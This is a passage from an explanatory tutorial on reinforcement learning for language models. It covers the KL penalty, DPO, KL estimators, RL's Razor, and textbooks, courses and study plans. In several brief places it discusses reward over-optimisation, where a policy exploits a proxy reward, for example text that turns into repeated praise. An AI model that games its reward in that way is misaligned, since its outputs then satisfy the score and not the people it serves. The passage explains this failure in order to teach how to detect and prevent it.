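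An entropy bonus alone would suit a robot with a few possible movements, but in a language model it would encourage all strings of tokens equally, and almost all of them are gibberish. The reference policy provides the missing information about which strings are sensible.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak because the probability can still be tiny. In the running example with β = 0.1, A's probability is less than one in 10,000.

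### Direct preference optimisation

Solving the formula for the reward turns it into a training method. This is the step that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took:

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and we can compute that reward from its probabilities. In the running example, the policy for β = 1 has a log-ratio of ln(0.587/0.3) = 0.671 for B and ln(0.360/0.5) = −0.329 for A. The difference is 1, which matches the difference between B's score of 2 and A's score of 1.

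In general, nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the log-ratios into the reward model's loss from earlier gives the DPO loss, with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)] − β ln[π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)])

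The human comparisons now train the policy directly. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Each comparison raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward model training, the update is larger when the rejected response has the higher implied reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

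| Concept | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and reference policy | Kept | Kept |
| Bradley–Terry model | Trains the reward model | Trains the policy |
| Reward | Output of a separate network | Implied by the policy's log-ratios |
| KL penalty | Explicit | Implicit, through the reference policy and β |
| Responses sampled during training | Yes | No |
| Value function and advantage | Estimated by a critic | Dropped |
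| Policy gradient, importance ratio, clip | Used | Replaced by the gradient of a supervised loss |

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found it better than PPO-based RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, and at least as good at summarising and single-turn dialogue. However, Ahmadian and colleagues later outperformed PPO with RLOO, so PPO was not the strongest baseline.

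DPO has the same optimum as penalised RLHF only if the comparisons determine the rewards. When each pair of responses has only one label, the loss can keep falling as the gap between their rewards grows, as it can when training a reward model. In ordinary RLHF, this gap is in the reward model's scores, and β still limits how far a given score can move the policy. DPO calculates the rewards from the policy's drift from the starting model, so the policy widens the gap by drifting, and the loss doesn't limit how far it goes.

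The loss also does not depend on how likely the two responses are in absolute terms. If training halved the probabilities of A and B and gave the remainder to C ("Give up"), the probability of C would rise to 0.6, but the loss on a comparison of A with B would not change. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert credits Pang and colleagues with one remedy, which is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response.

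### Estimating the divergence from samples

RLHF with an explicit penalty has to measure the KL divergence during training, and it can't add up the terms for every possible response. The program instead samples responses from the current policy and averages a quantity computed from their probabilities. John Schulman described three such quantities, which programmers call k1, k2 and k3. Writing ρ for π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

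k1 = −ln ρ

k2 = ½ (ln ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

For the β = 1 policy in the running example, whose true KL divergence is 0.205, a single sampled response gives these estimates:

| Estimator | If A | If B | If C | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.329 | 0.671 | −1.329 | 0.205 | 0.355 |
| k2 | 0.054 | 0.225 | 0.883 | 0.198 | 0.033 |
| k3 | 0.060 | 0.182 | 1.447 | 0.205 | 0.090 |
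| Whole next-token distributions | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.089 | 0.205 | 0.001 |

The first estimator, k1, is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. The term that k3 adds to k1, ρ − 1, averages zero and cancels much of the noise. The squared version, k2, is slightly wrong on average.

The last row illustrates the method in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025). At each position in the sampled response, the program compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not only the sampled one. At the start of the printer example, this gives 0.089, whichever token follows. After "Try" it adds 0.123, and after "Give", where only one token can follow, it adds nothing.

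### In the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still produce a wrong gradient. When the parameters change, the average of an estimate k changes for two reasons: the policy writes different responses, and the value of k for each response changes. The full gradient has a term for each:

∇E[k] = E[k ∇ln π(y)] + E[∇k]

InstructGPT and similar systems subtract βk from the reward and treat it as a constant when differentiating, so they get only the first term of the gradient. GRPO adds βk to the loss and differentiates it, so it gets only the second.

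In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found the second approach in several open-source projects and papers, and showed that it is generally wrong. For k1, the second term is the average of ∇ln π, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient, so including k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating k2 does give the correct gradient, even though k2 is the most biased of the three as an estimate of the KL.

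Differentiating k3 gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is the intended penalty with its two distributions swapped. This also pulls the policy towards the reference, but it leads to a different best policy. In the running example with β = 0.5, treating each response as one action, the best policy has probabilities 0.208, 0.746 and 0.045, compared with 0.182, 0.808 and 0.010 under the intended penalty. This makes the worst response more than four times as likely.

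Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with fresh samples.

| Estimator | Placed in | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
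| k3 | Loss | Gradient of the swapped divergence, token by token | Stable |

A short calculation suggests why k3 fails in the reward. If the whole response is treated as one action, the average gradient is that of KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π). For the β = 1 policy in the running example, this difference is 0.205 − 0.229, or −0.023 when computed from unrounded values. For the β = 0.5 policy it is about −0.22. Both values are negative, so the intended penalty for drifting has become a bonus.

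Of the two stable choices, putting k1 in the reward is the correct one, and it gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Tang and Munos saw little difference between a correct gradient and differentiating k3 when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.001. They suggest this was because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. When they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which was much further from it at the start, the choice made a large difference. Putting k1 in the reward is a safe default, and the error from GRPO's version probably grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

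### Does the penalty improve quality or only stop training earlier?

The penalty was originally meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. The best direct test comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) summarises them as showing that an explicit penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence, but no higher true score. In that respect, the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

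In the running example, stopping training early can produce the same policy as a KL penalty. Suppose each training step multiplies every response's probability by exp(0.1 × r) and rescales the results, with no penalty. Ten steps multiply the probabilities by exp(r) before rescaling, which gives exactly the best policy for β = 1. Twenty steps give the best policy for β = 0.5. A developer could reach any row of the earlier table by stopping at the right step. Real networks don't follow this path exactly, but the example explains why a penalty need not offer a better trade-off between reward and drift than early stopping.

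A penalty is still a convenient way to stop the drift, because the policy settles at a certain distance from the starting model and the developer doesn't have to end training at the right moment. In their 2019 work on language models, Ziegler and colleagues chose that distance in advance. Lambert describes their controller, which raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same KL, so they could be compared. Developers now usually fix a small β or leave the penalty out.

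The penalty may also stabilize training when the samples are old. Shah and colleagues trained two models on responses from policies several updates out of date. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while adding the k1 estimate to the reward or the k3 estimate to the loss kept training stable. No placement in these runs gave an exactly correct gradient, so the stability apparently doesn't require one.

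### Why reasoning training often leaves it out

The main reason for the penalty weakens when rewards are verifiable, because a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model. In Shah and colleagues' runs with fresh samples, accuracy fell as the penalty's weight, β, rose. Leaving the penalty out also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and those of Kimi K2 and K3 used neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

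*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakened the penalty on tokens where the model was unsure and kept it where the model was confident. On a small arithmetic task, this did slightly better than the standard penalty over nine random seeds, but the margins of error were wide.

For agents that take many turns, drift between the policy that generates the text and the policy in training has become a bigger concern than drift from the starting model. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt. Lambert, who worked on the project, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. Instability appeared in runs of more than ten turns and was absent below five. The cause seemed to be the growing gap between the two policies, which a comparison with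 the starting model doesn't address. The recipe therefore leaves out tokens whose probabilities under the two policies differ too much. Training without a KL penalty raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 20.5% to 29.6% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models trained with reinforcement learning forget surprisingly little of their other skills, even without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they did one set of runs with supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, which used right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated skills. With GRPO, accuracy on the new task rose while the old skills stayed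 nearly unchanged. The fine-tuned models reached similar accuracy only by losing much of their earlier ability, most severely in the mathematics runs.

The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, any even digit was correct, so many different policies were perfect. KL(π_ref ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, recognising clothes, while the size of the change in its weights explained at most 58%. With the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

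Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, which they named "RL's Razor", is that among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy training tends towards those closest to the starting model. The policy learns from responses it already gives, whereas a contractor's examples may be far from anything it would have written. Reinforcement learning might instead cause less forgetting because it also learns from bad responses. To test this, they trained the model on only its own correct responses, and it forgot about as little as with GRPO. When they used a method that included bad responses from another model, it forgot about as much as with fine-tuning.

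For the digit task, the researchers could calculate which perfectly accurate labels lay closest to the network's original behaviour. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the distribution a model learns than on the algorithm used to train it.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under simplifying conditions, policy gradients converge to the perfect policy closest to the starting one. If A and B are correct, this is the filtered policy, which gives A a probability of 0.625 and B 0.375. The proof treats training as repeatedly filtering the policy's responses and refitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps on three raw scores behave differently. By the earlier formula, the first step raises A's score by 0.10 and B's by 0.06, so A becomes more likely relative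 to B although both are correct. On-policy training can therefore lose variety even when the policy stays fairly close to the start.

The experiments used moderately sized models, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger KL on one task damages others. Their theorem is also less reassuring for RLHF than for reasoning training. With right-or-wrong rewards, many policies are perfect, and training can settle on one close to the starting model. With reward model scores of 1, 2 and 0, only the policy that always writes B earns the maximum, and it is 1.2 nats from the starting model. If B's high score is a mistake, on-policy sampling won't keep the model away from B, so RLHF still needs an explicit penalty or a way to stop training at the right time.

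## Textbooks and courses that teach these concepts

No single book covers all of these concepts well. The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), is the most direct source for decision processes, rewards, values and the policy gradient. However, it has no section on PPO or on rewards learned from comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is the best source for reward models, clipping and the KL penalty, but it covers decision processes in only about seven pages.

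Two free books cover both reinforcement learning and its use with language models. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2025) is a dense survey of the field with a chapter on language models. Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models* (2026) is a long introductory textbook that reaches RLHF in chapter 19 of 25. The numbers in this table refer to chapters and sections.

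| Concept | Sutton and Barto | Lambert | Murphy | Bista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision process and policy | 3.1, 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.1, 1.2 | 1, 2 |
| Reward | 3.2, 3.3, 17.4 | 3.1, 10.3 | 1.3.6 | 1.5 |
| Learned reward | None | 5, 11 | 6.2.2 | 19 |
| Values | 3.5, 5.1, 6.1 to 6.3 | 6.2.7, 6.4.1 | 2.1, 2.3, 3.2 | 3, 8.7, 8.8 |
| Policy gradient | 2.8, 13.1 to 13.5 | 6.2.1 to 6.2.4 | 3.1 | 7, 8 |
| Clipping | None (5.5 covers importance ratios) | 6.2.5, 6.2.6 | 3.3.3, 6.2.4 | 10.4, 10.5 |
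| KL penalty | None | 3.1.4, 15.1 | 3.6.4, 6.2.4.9 | 10.14, 19 |

Lambert's section numbers come from the free edition of 29 November 2026. Lambert reorganised the free edition in January 2026 to match the print edition's chapters, so the chapter numbers should work for both.

### What to read in Sutton and Barto

Section 2.8, on gradient bandit algorithms, is the best first reading on policy gradients. In four pages, it covers the same problem as the version of the printer example in which each whole response is one action. The agent makes a single choice, a softmax turns adjustable preferences into probabilities, and the average reward serves as a baseline. Readers can follow it without knowing about value functions.

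Readers who follow the book's own study plans could miss both section 2.8 and the full treatment of policy gradients in chapter 13. For a one-semester course, Sutton and Barto recommend the first ten chapters in order. For a broader course on machine learning, they suggest chapter 1, chapter 2 through section 2.4, chapter 3, and then a selection from the rest, which makes section 2.8 optional. Someone whose goal is to learn RLHF would do better to go from chapter 3 to chapter 13, stopping only at section 9.2 for the definition of the distribution over states.

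Section 3.2 introduces the reward hypothesis and explains that a reward should specify what the agent must achieve, not how to achieve it. Section 17.4, near the end of the book, complements it by discussing how hard it is to choose a reward in practice and how agents can find unintended ways to earn it.

Chapter 5 covers Monte Carlo methods and chapter 6 covers temporal-difference learning. Sutton and Barto rightly call chapter 6 the most important for reinforcement learning in general. However, most RLHF methods without a critic are Monte Carlo methods, because they update only after the final score is known. For RLHF, section 5.1 on learning from complete episodes and section 5.5 on importance sampling are at least as useful as chapter 6.

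### How the textbooks compare

| Book | Date and price | Level and mathematics | Exercises | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto | 2018; $110 in hardcover, free PDF | Newcomers who know some probability and calculus | Written problems throughout | PPO, reward models, language models |
| Lambert | July 2026; $59.99 in print, free online | Readers who already know some machine learning | Coding experiments in six chapters | Dynamic programming, Q-learning, most of temporal-difference learning |
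| Murphy | December 2025; free | Graduate students comfortable with probability | None | How to collect preference data, and room for slow explanation |
| Bista | August 2026; free | Readers with probability, linear algebra, calculus and programming | In every chapter | Depth on RLHF, which gets one chapter of 25 |

**Sutton and Barto** is the easiest of the four to learn from alone. It avoids a theorem-and-proof style and puts the heavier mathematics in shaded boxes that readers can skip. Asterisks mark the harder sections and exercises. The book's website offers a free PDF. Readers who send in their solutions to a chapter receive the official ones, although the official set is incomplete. The definitions of states, returns and values have not changed since the book came out in 2018, but because of its age it does not prepare readers for a policy that starts out as a competent language model.

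**Lambert** covers the widest range of topics that an RLHF practitioner needs, including preference data, over-optimisation and evaluation. In Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning fills about a quarter of the book and recommends the book to people who have finished a computer science degree. He also cautions in the free edition that it is a quick reference for getting started and leaves a comprehensive treatment to others. Chapter 6 moves from the plain policy gradient to GSPO and CISPO in about 20 pages, so a newcomer will probably have to read it twice.

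The free edition is the better one for studying the mathematics, because Lambert keeps correcting it. For example, a reader noticed that the derivation of the reward model's loss maximised the probability of a single comparison and then switched to the logarithm. That step is harmless for one comparison but wrong for the average over a dataset. Suppose one reward model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the labellers' choices in two comparisons, and another assigns 0.5 to both. The average probability is 0.5 for both models, but the average loss is 1.20 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Lambert explains in *Q&A 2* that the fix is to take the logarithm before averaging.

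**Murphy** is the best reference of the four but the worst first textbook. It begins with an agent whose internal state may differ from the state of the world, and only then simplifies to the Markov decision process. That order suits a reader who wants to understand agents with tools, whose text may not describe everything that has changed, but it makes the idea of a state hard to learn for the first time.

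Murphy is strongest in section 6.2.4, which briefly describes PPO, GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, RLOO and VinePPO in the same notation, so a researcher can quickly look up an unfamiliar method. That section also covers the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, with the earlier work on control as inference behind it in section 3.6. There are also sections on multi-turn conversations and implementation.

**Bista** explains more slowly than Murphy and connects each idea to code, with exercises at the end of every chapter. Most of the running examples concern drones and communication networks, so they won't help much with text. For readers interested in language models, Bista recommends chapters 1 to 11, 19 and 20, and 22 to 25, in that order. Just over 60 of the first eleven chapters' roughly 205 pages cover deep Q-networks, their successors and soft actor-critic, a method used mainly for continuous control.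 A reader could skip chapters 4, 5, 6 and 11 and still follow the chapters on policy gradients and PPO.

Section 8.12 may be the most useful part of Bista's book for RLHF. It goes directly from REINFORCE with a baseline to RLOO and group-relative advantages. The book is only a few months old and readers have had little time to find its errors, so Sutton and Barto is the safer choice for definitions.

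Another option is Kulkarni's *A Practical Guide to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 402-page book for intermediate and advanced readers that emphasizes applications. Lambert's book covers much of the same material and is free, so it makes sense to start there.

### Courses on RLHF and language models

**Lambert's course** has about 12 hours of free video, with slides. Its lectures follow the book. Lecture 1 covers chapters 1 to 3, lecture 2 covers fine-tuning and reward models, and lectures 3 and 4 cover the mathematics and then the code of chapter 6. Lecture 6 covers DPO, and lectures 9 and 10 cover over-optimisation and the KL penalty. In *Post-training course* (2026), a set of answers to viewers' questions, Lambert says the course is meant for students early in a master's or PhD in AI who know the basics of machine learning and language models.

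Lambert's Lecture 3 gives the clearest derivation of the policy gradient for readers who want to implement it. It pairs each line of algebra with the operation a program performs. One table compares the variance and bias of six quantities that can multiply the gradient of the log-probability, including the total reward, the advantage and the TD error. The table helps readers see REINFORCE, RLOO and PPO as variations on one formula.

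The course's exercises are coding experiments at the end of the book's chapters. Learners fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, train a Bradley–Terry reward model on UltraFeedback (a public set of preference data), apply GRPO to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, run DPO, and build a rejection-sampling pipeline for grade-school mathematics. Lambert suggests starting with fine-tuning or DPO, because neither requires generating responses during training. The GRPO experiment uses a reasoning task with checkable answers, so learners who do every experiment will train a reward model and use reinforcement learning, but may never use the two together.

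**ARENA**, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, fills this gap. It is a programme for people entering AI safety, and its exercises are free online. The reinforcement learning chapter goes from bandits and decision processes through Q-learning and PPO to RLHF. In the last unit, learners add a value output to GPT-2 and train it with PPO and a KL penalty. They first use the number of full stops in the text as the reward, then a classifier that scores the sentiment of film reviews. The classifier replaces a reward model trained on comparisons, but everything else matches the third step of RLHF. The full-stop reward also demonstrates over-optimisation, since learners can easily see what the policy is exploiting.

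**Stanford's CS336**, "Language Modeling from Scratch", has the most demanding exercise. In the spring 2025 version, students fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and then trained it with GRPO. They tested the effects of the baseline, of dividing by the standard deviation or the response length, and of clipping when they reused a batch. Researchers argue about these design choices in papers, so the assignment is good preparation for research. An optional part covered DPO. The four earlier assignments require students to build a language model and much of its training software, but a self-taught reader who already knows PyTorch, the usual library for neural networks, can do this one without them.

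Stanford's **CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning** emphasizes robotics and language models. The university describes it as more applied than CS234. The course has three homework assignments, a midterm and a final project. In 2025, the default project was to fine-tune a small Qwen model with supervised learning, DPO and RLOO.

### General courses on reinforcement learning

**David Silver's 2015 lectures** at University College London are still a good spoken companion to Sutton and Barto. Of the ten, lecture 2 covers decision processes, lecture 4 covers Monte Carlo and temporal-difference estimates, and lecture 7 covers policy gradients, though they all predate PPO. In the coursework, students learn the value function of a simple card game, which is a good exercise on values but involves no text.

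**Berkeley's CS285** goes further into deep reinforcement learning. Lambert recommends the 2023 version, along with Silver's lectures and Sutton and Barto. In that version, lecture 5 covers policy gradients, lecture 6 adds a critic, and lecture 9 explains trust regions. Language models appear only in lecture 21, and the homework uses games and simulated robots. It is the best of these general courses for following proofs of why small policy updates are safe.

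**Stanford's CS234** is broader and has added RLHF to a classical syllabus. In the winter 2026 version, Brunskill's *Lecture 8* (2026) moves from policy gradients to imitation learning, RLHF and, if time allows, DPO. Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* lists assignments on the basics of RLHF training but doesn't mention training a language model. Stanford's *Lecture Materials* lists recordings and slides from 2024, including a guest lecture on DPO by three of its inventors, Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell. That lecture is worth watching even for people who skip the rest of the course.

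OpenAI released **Spinning Up in Deep RL** in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT, for people who asked how to get started in AI safety. Its last major update, in January 2020, added a PyTorch version of the code. It contains no language models or reward models, but its code is still useful because each algorithm is a short, nearly self-contained program with few of the extra tricks that make a production library hard to read. Its page on PPO is one of the shortest good explanations of clipping.

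**Hugging Face's deep reinforcement learning course** is the gentlest introduction to coding these algorithms. Learners train agents for small games in a browser, and write REINFORCE in unit 4 and PPO in unit 8. RLHF appears only as optional reading at the end. Anyone who can already program a neural network will probably learn more from ARENA in the same time.

The next table gives the lecture or unit for each concept in the five courses that cover most of them. The CS285 numbers are from 2023.

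| Concept | Lambert's course | ARENA | Silver | CS285 | Spinning Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision process and policy | Lectures 1, 3 | Introduction to RL | Lecture 2 | Lecture 4 | Part 1 |
| Reward | Lecture 1 | Introduction to RL | Lecture 1 | Lecture 4 | Part 1 |
| Learned reward | Lecture 2 | RLHF, with a ready-made classifier | None | Lectures 20, 21 | None |
| Values | Lecture 3 | Q-learning and DQN, PPO | Lectures 2, 4 | Lectures 6, 7 | Part 1 |
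| Policy gradient | Lecture 3 | PPO | Lecture 7 | Lecture 5 | Part 3 |
| Clipping | Lectures 3, 4 | PPO | None | Lecture 9, on trust regions | PPO page |
| KL penalty | Lectures 3, 10 | RLHF | None | Lecture 21 | None |

Four of the nine courses include coding work in which students train a language model: Lambert's, ARENA, CS336 and CS224R. Silver's lectures, the 2023 version of CS285, Spinning Up and the Hugging Face course do not. Whether CS234 does is unclear from its course description.

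### What a standard course teaches that basic RLHF hardly uses

A large part of any standard reinforcement learning course covers dynamic programming, Q-learning and model-based planning, none of which is needed to train a chatbot.

Dynamic programming computes exact values by working backwards through every state. Text has too many states for this, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses. The method is useful for problems small enough to check by hand. In the printer example, it gives exact values of 1.375 after "Try" and 1.1 at the start, and a programmer can test a new critic against these before using it on real text. Chapter 4 of Sutton and Barto's textbook and lecture 3 of Silver's course cover dynamic programming.

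Q-learning can use data that any policy produced. Basic RLHF has little need for that, because the current model can always write more responses. Q-learning becomes more attractive when a developer has a large store of old attempts and new ones are slow or risky, for example when an agent works for hours or a mistake affects a real customer. Section 11.3 of Sutton and Barto, on the "deadly triad", is worth reading before trying Q-learning on a language model. Learning can diverge when a method combines approximate values, bootstrapping and off-policy data, as Q-learning with a neural network does.

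Model-based planning chooses an action by predicting how the world will respond to it. For a single response, there is only the score to predict, but an agent about to delete files or send an email could avoid an irreversible mistake by predicting the result. Planning is also useful when a program can check answers, because a search can then explore several lines of reasoning and keep the promising ones. Chapter 8 of Sutton and Barto covers the basic ideas. Murphy covers learned models in chapter 4 and has a section on using language models to predict what the world will do.

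Other chapters aren't needed for RLHF. Section 9.5 of Sutton and Barto describes ways to build input features by hand, which is unnecessary with a language model. Chapters 14 and 15 cover psychology and neuroscience, and are interesting for their own sake. Much of the other two general books covers multi-agent learning and control with continuous actions, which ordinary RLHF doesn't use.

### Classical reinforcement learning first, or RLHF first?

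University courses teach these concepts in different orders. A 2026 McGill course followed Sutton and Barto section by section through Q-learning, off-policy learning and policy gradients before reaching RLHF on 24 February. A University of Washington course that began on 24 September 2025 introduced RLHF two days later, in its second lecture, and covered other ways of learning from people in week 4. *CS 5955/6955 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) taught learned rewards before language models, with homework on reward learning in late February and InstructGPT on 1 April.

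The best reason to start with the classical material is that it separates the problem from the methods. Sutton and Barto point out that "reinforcement learning" refers to a type of problem, a group of methods and a field of study, and that mixing up the problem with the methods causes many confusions. In RLHF, for example, PPO and DPO are different ways to pursue the same objective, but a reader who has learned the algorithms without the problem may think that each has a different goal.

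Classical training also helps when something goes wrong or the task changes. Someone who has proved that a baseline can't depend on the sampled action is more likely to notice when a new method breaks that rule than someone who has only copied GRPO's formula. When a chatbot becomes an agent that makes many decisions with uncertain results, the classical theory describes its situation better than the simplified version for single responses.

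One argument for starting with RLHF is that it saves time. Sutton and Barto's textbook has more than 300 pages before its first chapter on policy gradients, the method RLHF mainly uses. The classical material also gives students expectations that are wrong for language models. Students who learn from games and robots expect a policy trained from scratch, a reward function that is given and a discount factor, and Lambert lists all three among the ways RLHF differs. The same background led people to expect REINFORCE to be too noisy to be useful, a view Ahmadian and colleagues had to argue against.

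People who want to read RLHF papers do better to start with an RLHF text, provided they pause to read chapter 3 of Sutton and Barto for the definitions and section 2.8 for the policy gradient. Those two parts provide most of the benefit of the classical route in under 30 pages. Future researchers should begin with the classical definitions, because they will need to judge methods that no textbook covers yet, but they don't need to finish Sutton and Barto before they train a language model.

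Whichever comes first, the change of notation causes trouble. Some symbols mean one thing in Sutton and Barto and another in the RLHF literature:

| Symbol | In Sutton and Barto | In Lambert and most RLHF papers |
|---|---|---|
| β | A step size | The weight of the KL penalty |
| ε | The chance of taking a random action | PPO's clipping range |
| θ | The policy's parameters | The policy's or the reward model's parameters |
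| Reward for the action at step t | R_{t+1} | Usually r_t |

Lambert acknowledges that chapter 6 of the RLHF book drifted between the two ways of numbering rewards. Readers also ask why textbooks write REINFORCE as a gradient and PPO as an objective. Both forms lead to the same kind of update, but PPO's gradient has a different formula on each side of the clipping limits, so it is shorter to write the objective and let the software differentiate it. Lambert explains that papers take the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, while programs usually take the maximum because they minimise a loss with the opposite sign.

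### A short order of study, for reading RLHF papers

This reading route is under 100 pages, mostly from Lambert's free edition. It covers policy gradients before value functions because many current methods have no critic. The exercises need only pen and paper, and the answers are in the last column.

| Concept | Read | Exercise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision process and policy | Lambert 3.1; Sutton and Barto 3.1 | A chatbot may ask one question before it answers. Write down the states, actions and transitions. Which part does the policy not control? | The user's reply |
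| Reward | Sutton and Barto 3.2 and 3.3 | Write a scoring rule for "a short, accurate summary". Then write a bad summary that scores well. | Any rule that only counts words and matching names can be fooled |
| Learned reward | Lambert 5.1 | 80% of people prefer B to A, and 80% prefer A to C. What are the gaps in score, and how often should B beat C? | ln 4 = 1.39 each; 94% |
| Policy gradient | Sutton and Barto 2.8; Lambert 6.2.1 to 6.2.4 | A, B and C are equally likely and score 1, 2 and 0. Find the gradient for each raw score. | 0, +0.333, −0.333 |
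| Values | Sutton and Barto 3.5; Lambert 6.2.7 | After "Try", the model writes "restarting" 60% of the time and "again" otherwise. Find the value and both advantages. | 1.6; +0.4 and −0.6 |
| Clipping | Lambert 6.2.5 and 6.2.6 | With ε = 0.2, which updates vanish at ratios of 0.7 and 1.3? | At 0.7, those with a negative advantage; at 1.3, those with a positive one |
| KL penalty | Lambert 3.1.4 and 15.1 | Two equally likely responses score 1 and 0. How often does the best policy write the better one at β = 1 and at β = 0.5? | 73%; 88% |

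After that, chapter 14 of Lambert covers over-optimisation. The InstructGPT paper is a good first paper to read in full because it uses nearly every concept in the table. Ahmadian and colleagues' *Back to Basics* is a good second because it removes parts of PPO one by one, which lets readers check whether they understand what each part was for. Lambert's *RLHF Book* website has a one-page summary of the main algorithms that is useful to keep open while reading both papers.

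Readers who find the pages on policy gradients too dense can watch Lambert's lecture 3 before rereading chapter 6. They can skip GSPO, CISPO and the other variants until they read a paper that uses them.

### A longer order of study, for doing research

This route assumes some experience with PyTorch. Each concept has a reading and a coding exercise. The early exercises run on any laptop, but the later ones need a graphics processor.

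| Concept | Read | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Decision process and policy | Sutton and Barto 3; Murphy 1.2 | Program a two-turn conversation with a scripted user, and find out how often the user must reply for a question to be worth asking |
| Reward | Sutton and Barto 17.4; Murphy 1.3.6; Lambert 14 | Train an agent in a small maze with a bonus for every step, then with a potential-based bonus, and compare the routes it learns |
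| Learned reward | Lambert 5 and 11 | Train the reward model in Lambert's chapter 5 experiment, then check on new responses whether its scores rise with length |
| Values | Sutton and Barto 5.1, 6.1 to 6.3 and 7.1; Murphy 3.2.2 | Estimate the values in the random-walk example of Sutton and Barto's chapter 6 with Monte Carlo and with TD learning, and compare their errors |
| Policy gradient | Sutton and Barto 2.8 and 13.1 to 13.5; Lambert's lecture 3 | Write REINFORCE for responses A, B and C, with and without a baseline, and measure the variance |
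| Clipping | Sutton and Barto 5.5; Lambert 6.2.5 to 6.3; Spinning Up's PPO page | In the CS336 assignment, reuse each batch several times with the clip and without it |
| KL penalty | Lambert 15; Murphy 3.6 and 6.2.4 | Run ARENA's RLHF exercise with β at zero and at several larger values, and plot reward against KL divergence |

Several of these exercises have known answers, so mistakes are easy to find. In the conversation exercise, suppose the question scores 0.5, the answer after a reply scores 3, and the best immediate response scores 2. Asking is then worthwhile if the user replies more than half the time, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. In the REINFORCE exercise, the variance for B's raw score at the starting policy should be about 0.56 without a baseline and about 0.07 with one. In the maze, only the per-step bonus should be able to change the best route.

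The KL exercise has no single right answer. Learners should check the plot and also read a few dozen samples from each run, because the reward can look good even when the text has turned into repeated praise for a film. The exercise works well as the last one because it combines the policy, the reward, the critic, the clip and the penalty in one program.

A sensible first project is to combine the two separate exercises in Lambert's course by training a small language model against the reward model from the third row. The student can score the outputs with a larger reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and look for the point where that score starts to fall. The project is small enough for one person and covers reward model overoptimization, the failure most specific to RLHF.

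Researchers who plan to work on agents should then return to some of the material this order skips. In Sutton and Barto, sections 6.5 and 11.3 cover Q-learning and its dangers, and chapter 8 covers planning. Section 6.2.5 of Murphy covers training over several turns.
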